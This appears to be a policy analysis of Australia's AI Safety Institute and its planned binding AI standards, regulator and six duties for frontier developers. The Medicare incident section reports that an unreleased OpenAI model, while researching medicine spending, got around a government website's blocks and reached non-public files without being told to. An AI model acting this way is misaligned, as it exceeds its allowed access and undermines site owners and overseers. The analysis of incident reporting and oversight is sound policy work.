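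A critic in Information Age's *Australia to establish AI safety institute* wanted the institute to have a mission statement centred on frontier risks. The institute's published goals are broader, and its staff also monitor how AI affects families, workers and businesses. This wider scope helps regulators with the harms they already handle, but it spreads a small budget more thinly. Alex Hawke, the Liberal–National opposition's industry spokesman, said the announcement did "not make up for Labor's dithering" and accused the government of sending mixed messages, noting that Husic still publicly supported an AI Act.

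The coalition had wanted the institute to be independent, but it is part of the industry department. The UK institute is also part of a government department, so this alone does not rule out good work. The difficulty is that Ayres is responsible for attracting AI investment as well as for testing AI models. His agreement with Anthropic covers data centres, start-ups and productivity as well as safety. The institute also works closely with the National AI Centre, whose focus on adoption had worried Sadler in 2024.

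Ministers replied, in effect, that there was little conflict to manage. Charlton called safety and innovation "partners", arguing that people will not use technology they distrust. That is often true in the long run, but a government can still find it awkward to publish bad news about a company it is courting. Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would operate transparently and publish research. That promise's value will depend on whether the institute publishes findings that a developer or minister would rather keep quiet.

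Access to models may matter more than money or independence. A developer can decide which models to show the institute, how early and for how long, and the agreement with Anthropic does not change this. Partnerships with the UK and Canadian institutes could help, but those institutes also need developers to cooperate. The government now plans to involve the institute in mandatory assessments under its proposed standards, which could give it a stronger position if Parliament passes them.

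### The released emails

Emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom-of-information law show how closely Good Ancestors worked with Charlton's office. The department blacked out most names, but several writers identify their organisation or refer to its work.

The contact began months before the announcement. In July 2025, after a meeting, an advocate wrote in response to a "provocation" from the minister, arguing that Australia could "invent the airbags and crumple zones of AI" and that a safety institute would help build a market for independent testing. In August, the minister's office received a study in which about 60 experts considered whether existing regulators could manage particular AI threats. They found that no specific regulator was responsible for some nationally significant risks from general-purpose AI.

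On 20 November, five days before the announcement, advocates met an adviser at Parliament House. They then sent a proposal for an institute, drafted with the Gradient Institute about a year earlier. The adviser called their input "very helpful".

At 8.27 am on 24 November, Charlton's office asked an outside contact for a chat. By 11.15 am the contact had sent a quotation calling a world-leading institute "one of the best ways to keep Australians safe". The office replied, "Fantastic, thanks heaps!" Ministers announced the institute the next day, but their media release quoted only the ministers, so the office may have wanted the endorsement for journalists.

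The contact almost certainly worked for Good Ancestors, because a later message in the same email chain describes the charity's work in the first person. Sadler is the obvious candidate, but his name is not visible on the quotation.

That later message, from 9 December, was about recruitment. Good Ancestors had received almost 150 responses to a survey of people at AI companies, non-profits, universities and other countries' institutes. The survey asked what would persuade them to work for an Australian institute and what would put them off. The writer warned that such people "aren't browsing APS [Australian Public Service] jobs" and sent a three-page summary of the first results.

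This is good evidence of access, but it does not establish that the letters or the charity led the government to create the institute. Ayres said that officials had been working on the institute for months, and he already expected the money to appear in the budget update. A proposal sent five days before the announcement could hardly have started that work, though officials may have seen it earlier. The request for a quotation suggests that the government had already decided and was looking for people to welcome the decision.

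The charity is more likely to have influenced the details. Its survey arrived before the government appointed a general manager, when advice on recruitment would have been most useful. In the November emails, the advocates also recalled that their proposal had identified AI agents as a gap in other institutes' work. The Australian institute's first completed research project was about agents, and its partner was the Gradient Institute, which had helped draft the proposal. However, the Gradient Institute was an obvious choice for that work, and other institutes had become interested in agents by then.

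At the same November meeting, the advocates also asked that the National AI Plan announce mandatory safety screening of imported synthetic DNA, which they said would be "very achievable and free". The adviser followed this up with the department, but the plan mentioned only a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI. The coalition was still asking for the screening in May 2026.

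## The 2026 plan for binding standards and a safety regulator

### The July speech

The government turned back towards mandatory rules in July 2026, but at first the change had little to do with catastrophic risk. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". They would build on expectations for large data centres that the government had announced in March.

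Most of the speech was about electricity, water, copyright and jobs. Companies building large data centres would have to pay for new power supply, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and use as little water as possible. No company could train AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist controlled how the work was used and what it cost.

Albanese compared AI with social media, saying the world should have set limits on social media a decade earlier. The coalition had made a similar case for acting early, but Albanese applied it mainly to where companies build and what they pay for. He argued that Australia can set the terms because it has the land and energy AI needs. This gives the government leverage over companies that want to build in Australia, but much less over a developer that trains its models elsewhere.

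He said little about the dangers of the models themselves. On national security he mentioned propaganda and disinformation, but not loss of control, biological weapons or the new AI Safety Institute. He also said the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment. *AI in Australia's interests*, the media release Albanese, Ayres and Charlton issued with the speech, did mention the institute. It also listed safety, after energy and water, among the requirements companies would have to meet, but did not describe any safety requirement.

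The following week, the ministers published their safety priorities, which did not fill that gap. Fraser (2026), writing for ADM+S, listed them as a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, automated decisions by government, and consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, where a business uses personal data to set each customer's price. There was also no sign of a dedicated regulator. Charlton had said earlier that month that the government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026).

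The speech still changed the coalition's prospects, because the government had committed to an AI bill. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* rightly called the announcement "significant", since the government had rejected a standalone AI law seven months earlier. Albanese also created an Office of AI in his department that day to coordinate the standards. Advocates of safety rules now had to persuade the government to add them to a planned bill, which is usually easier than persuading it to start one.

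In August, state and territory leaders discussed the plan at National Cabinet, their regular meeting with the prime minister. Albanese said afterwards, in *Press conference*, that he expected draft legislation by the end of the year and a law early in 2027. He and the premiers talked about power prices and the location of data centres, not frontier models. But he said the Commonwealth could legislate under its corporations power. The Constitution extends that power to foreign corporations, so the government should be able to use it to regulate developers such as OpenAI as well as data centre owners.

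### The Medicare incident

Safety became a much larger part of the plan after OpenAI told the government in September about the breach of the Medicare statistics portal. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June when it got around the website's blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI had not released the model, and nobody appears to have told it to break in.

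The direct harm was small. Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data was aggregated and had since become public. The government was angrier about how it found out. OpenAI sent its notice to a generic email inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The company later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

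The government commissioned a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, describes the model's behaviour as "mis-aligned activity", meaning it conflicted with the developer's intentions. The AI Safety Institute and the Australian Signals Directorate took part, as did Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered. PM&C wanted the reviewers to consider whether existing offences and penalties were adequate, and to inform the development of the AI standards. This was probably how a bill about data centres and copyright came to include the safety of frontier models.

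The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre has also issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on reducing those risks. In 2024 the industry department considered the likelihood and severity of losing control of AI unclear. The June incident gave officials a real case to work from, but it did not settle that question, because an agent that gets past a website's blocks is a long way from one that humans cannot stop.

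### The review's recommendations

On 10 November the government published the reviewers' 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not release the full review. Albanese suggested the reason was national security, while Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Marles's claim is hard to assess without the report, and it seems at odds with the government having learned about the breach from the company responsible.

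Accepting the recommendations also doesn't by itself commit the government to mandatory reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the reviewers as asking the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that this creates no new duty. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) described it more strongly, as a recommendation to make AI companies report cyber incidents. The government went further than the reviewers by announcing on the same day that it would make companies report incidents.

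The reviewers also wanted officials to consider ways to encourage timely reports, including reports of near misses. One option was to protect companies that disclose a problem, much as existing rules limit how the government can use information that organisations share about cyber incidents. Near misses are worth collecting because they should be much more common than disasters, and because often only the company knows about them.

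In their most far-reaching recommendation, the reviewers asked the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both. A company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct would commit the offence if it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

A failure-to-prevent offence is meant to address a gap that autonomous agents create. Many offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and when an agent breaks into a system without being told to, there may be nobody who intended it. McGuirk reported that it was unclear whether the June breach had broken any Australian law. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the offence, prosecutors could concentrate on the precautions the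 company took.

The reach of the offence would depend on what counts as reasonable. Developers cannot yet reliably prevent misaligned behaviour, so a court might find that a company had taken every reasonable step and harm had still occurred. The offence could also weaken the reporting scheme, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report. The government could reduce this risk by protecting companies that report promptly and punishing concealment more heavily, but it has not said how the offence and the reporting scheme would work together.

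### The six duties

At the same press conference, Albanese announced a safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies, all of which would go into the planned law. The government has described each duty in about a sentence.

| Duty | What the government has specified | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | They must cover every stage of development and deployment | Which controls, and how strong they must be |
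| Risk management | Companies must identify and manage serious risks from their models | Which risks are serious, and how much risk is too much |
| Incident reports | Companies must notify the government rapidly, including about misaligned behaviour | The deadline, and how serious an incident must be |
| Independent evaluation | Companies must allow it, and the AI Safety Institute would carry it out | Whether it happens before release, how much access testers get, and what follows a bad result |
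| Safety and security frameworks | Companies must maintain and publish them | What they must contain, and whether a company can be penalised for breaking its own |
| Updated standards | Companies must respond as rules and technology change | Who updates the rules, and how soon companies must comply |

The incident duty responds most directly to the June breach, but it would have shortened only part of the delay in telling the government. According to the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI became aware of the breach in August and told the government in mid-September. Roughly half of the delay, or more, came before the company knew about the breach, and a notification deadline would not have shortened that part. OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents more closely, which the government might require under the security or risk management duties, depending on how it writes them.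 When a journalist asked Albanese whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

Independent evaluation may be the most important duty for catastrophic risk, because the institute would no longer depend on developers' goodwill. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cited officials as saying the institute would do the assessments itself. White added in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the institute on technical oversight. This division of labour is sensible, since the regulator could act on the institute's findings. However, the assessments would be a large job for an institute with such a small budget, and they would be far less useful after a model's release than before it.

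#### Who would have to comply

The government describes frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models. It has not set a threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but it dates quickly as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. A description lasts longer but gives companies more room to argue that it does not cover them. The bill will need a threshold, a description, or a regulator with the power to name the companies.

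Nearly all of these companies are foreign. McGuirk reported that the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. This would presumably cover OpenAI, which is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. It is less clear how the standards would apply to a developer with no Australian office or customers. Its agents could still reach Australian websites, as OpenAI's unreleased model did, and if it published a model for download, Australians could run it without dealing with the company again. The government has not explained how the regulator would enforce a penalty against such a developer.

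#### What the regulator could do

Ministers have promised "significant" penalties but given no amounts. They have not announced a power to stop a release or to make a company withdraw a model. This gap would be tolerable for most regulated harms, because a large fine deters the next company. It matters more for the risks the coalition has written about since 2023, where the first serious failure might be the one regulation was meant to prevent. A company that found a severe risk would have to "manage" it, but the government has not yet said whether the company could still release the model.

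The new plan is narrower than the guardrails proposed in 2024 but probably stronger for the companies it covers. The earlier proposal covered high-risk uses and all general-purpose models, and placed duties on organisations deploying AI. The six duties announced in November would not apply to a bank using a hiring tool, and they do not include telling people when AI makes a decision about them or giving them a way to challenge it. But the 2024 proposal could have let developers assess themselves, whereas the government now wants its own institute to do the testing. Focusing on frontier developers also avoids Good Ancestors' objection to a single set of rules for everyone.

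### What exists so far

Several reports made the plan sound more advanced than it was. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that the government "has established" the regulator, and White called it "newly formed". *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) carried a headline saying that Australia "legislates" the duties, although Mills wrote in the article that legislation was expected in early 2027.

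Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) correctly reported that the government would establish the regulator under future legislation. Ten days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described the regulator as planned. The government has promised more consultation before it gives further details, and has not given a date for introducing the bill. A parliamentary committee on AI, to which an OpenAI executive had apologised for the breach, was due to report by 30 November.

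No frontier company has to comply with any of the six duties until Parliament passes a law. Albanese nevertheless called Australia a "first mover". Australia may be the first country to put data centres, copyright and frontier safety into one law, but the European Union's AI Act already places comparable safety duties on developers of the most capable models.

### Reactions

OpenAI said it was studying the proposed measures and would work with the government on the legislation. That is easy for a company to say while it is still apologising and the duties are only a sentence long. Its position will be easier to judge once a draft includes deadlines and penalties.

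Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to attract the computing power used to train AI models, and named copyright licensing as the main obstacle. She has a point, because a developer with expensive equipment in Australia has more to lose by defying an Australian regulator. But the government might hesitate to punish a company whose investment it had worked to attract. Her view of copyright also conflicts with Albanese's promise in July to give artists control over their work.

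Academics at Monash University mostly approved of the plan but wanted it to go further. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), Chetan Arora, who works on requirements for AI agents, called it "a genuinely good first step" but said that with reporting, the government only learns about a breach afterwards. He saw the Medicare incident as a failure of permissions, because the agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop when a website refused it access. He proposed that companies document what each agent may do alone, what needs a human's approval and what it must never do. They would also have to justify using a particularly powerful agent before deploying it.

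Arora's proposal would make it easier to work out who was at fault after an incident, but whether it would prevent one depends on how a company enforces the limits. The model in June had already worked around blocks meant to keep it out, and a written instruction might not have stopped it either. Controls outside the model, such as restricting which websites it can reach, would be more reliable.

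Geoff Webb, another Monash professor, wanted the law to make clear that those who create and deploy AI systems are responsible for what the systems do. The coalition had asked for much the same in 2025. The six duties do not cover who compensates victims, and the proposed criminal offence would punish a company without necessarily making it compensate them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, went further, telling the Guardian that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies were too rich for fines to work. As worded, the reviewers' failure-to-prevent offence targets companies, not their executives.

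The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing. It wanted the government to set skill requirements for people who evaluate models and investigate incidents.

Unions were already interested in enforcement. In Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions expected the AI Safety Institute to help hold technology companies accountable. Unions have also sought a licensing scheme for AI. Licensing would add the enforcement power missing from the November announcement, since a regulator can normally refuse or withdraw a licence. It would also be slower and more expensive to run, and the regulator would need the expertise to decide when a model was safe enough to license.

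### The letter on synthetic DNA

One of the coalition's requests does not need an AI law. On 4 May 2026, more than two months before Albanese's speech, the coalition published a letter asking the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, to require safety screening of imported synthetic DNA. Laboratories order this DNA from specialist manufacturers for ordinary research. Screening means checking the order and the customer for signs of danger before the DNA is shipped.

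The signatories wanted Collins to use her existing biosecurity powers, such as by setting conditions on import permits, so she would not have to wait for Parliament. The measure would also work regardless of which AI model a person had used. An Australian regulator may struggle to control a downloadable model published overseas, but anyone using its advice to make a pathogen would still need physical materials, some of which are imported.

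Screening at the border would miss DNA made within Australia, but it is a small and fairly cheap step against a danger that Charlton himself raised in July. It is unclear whether Collins has replied to the letter or changed any permit conditions.
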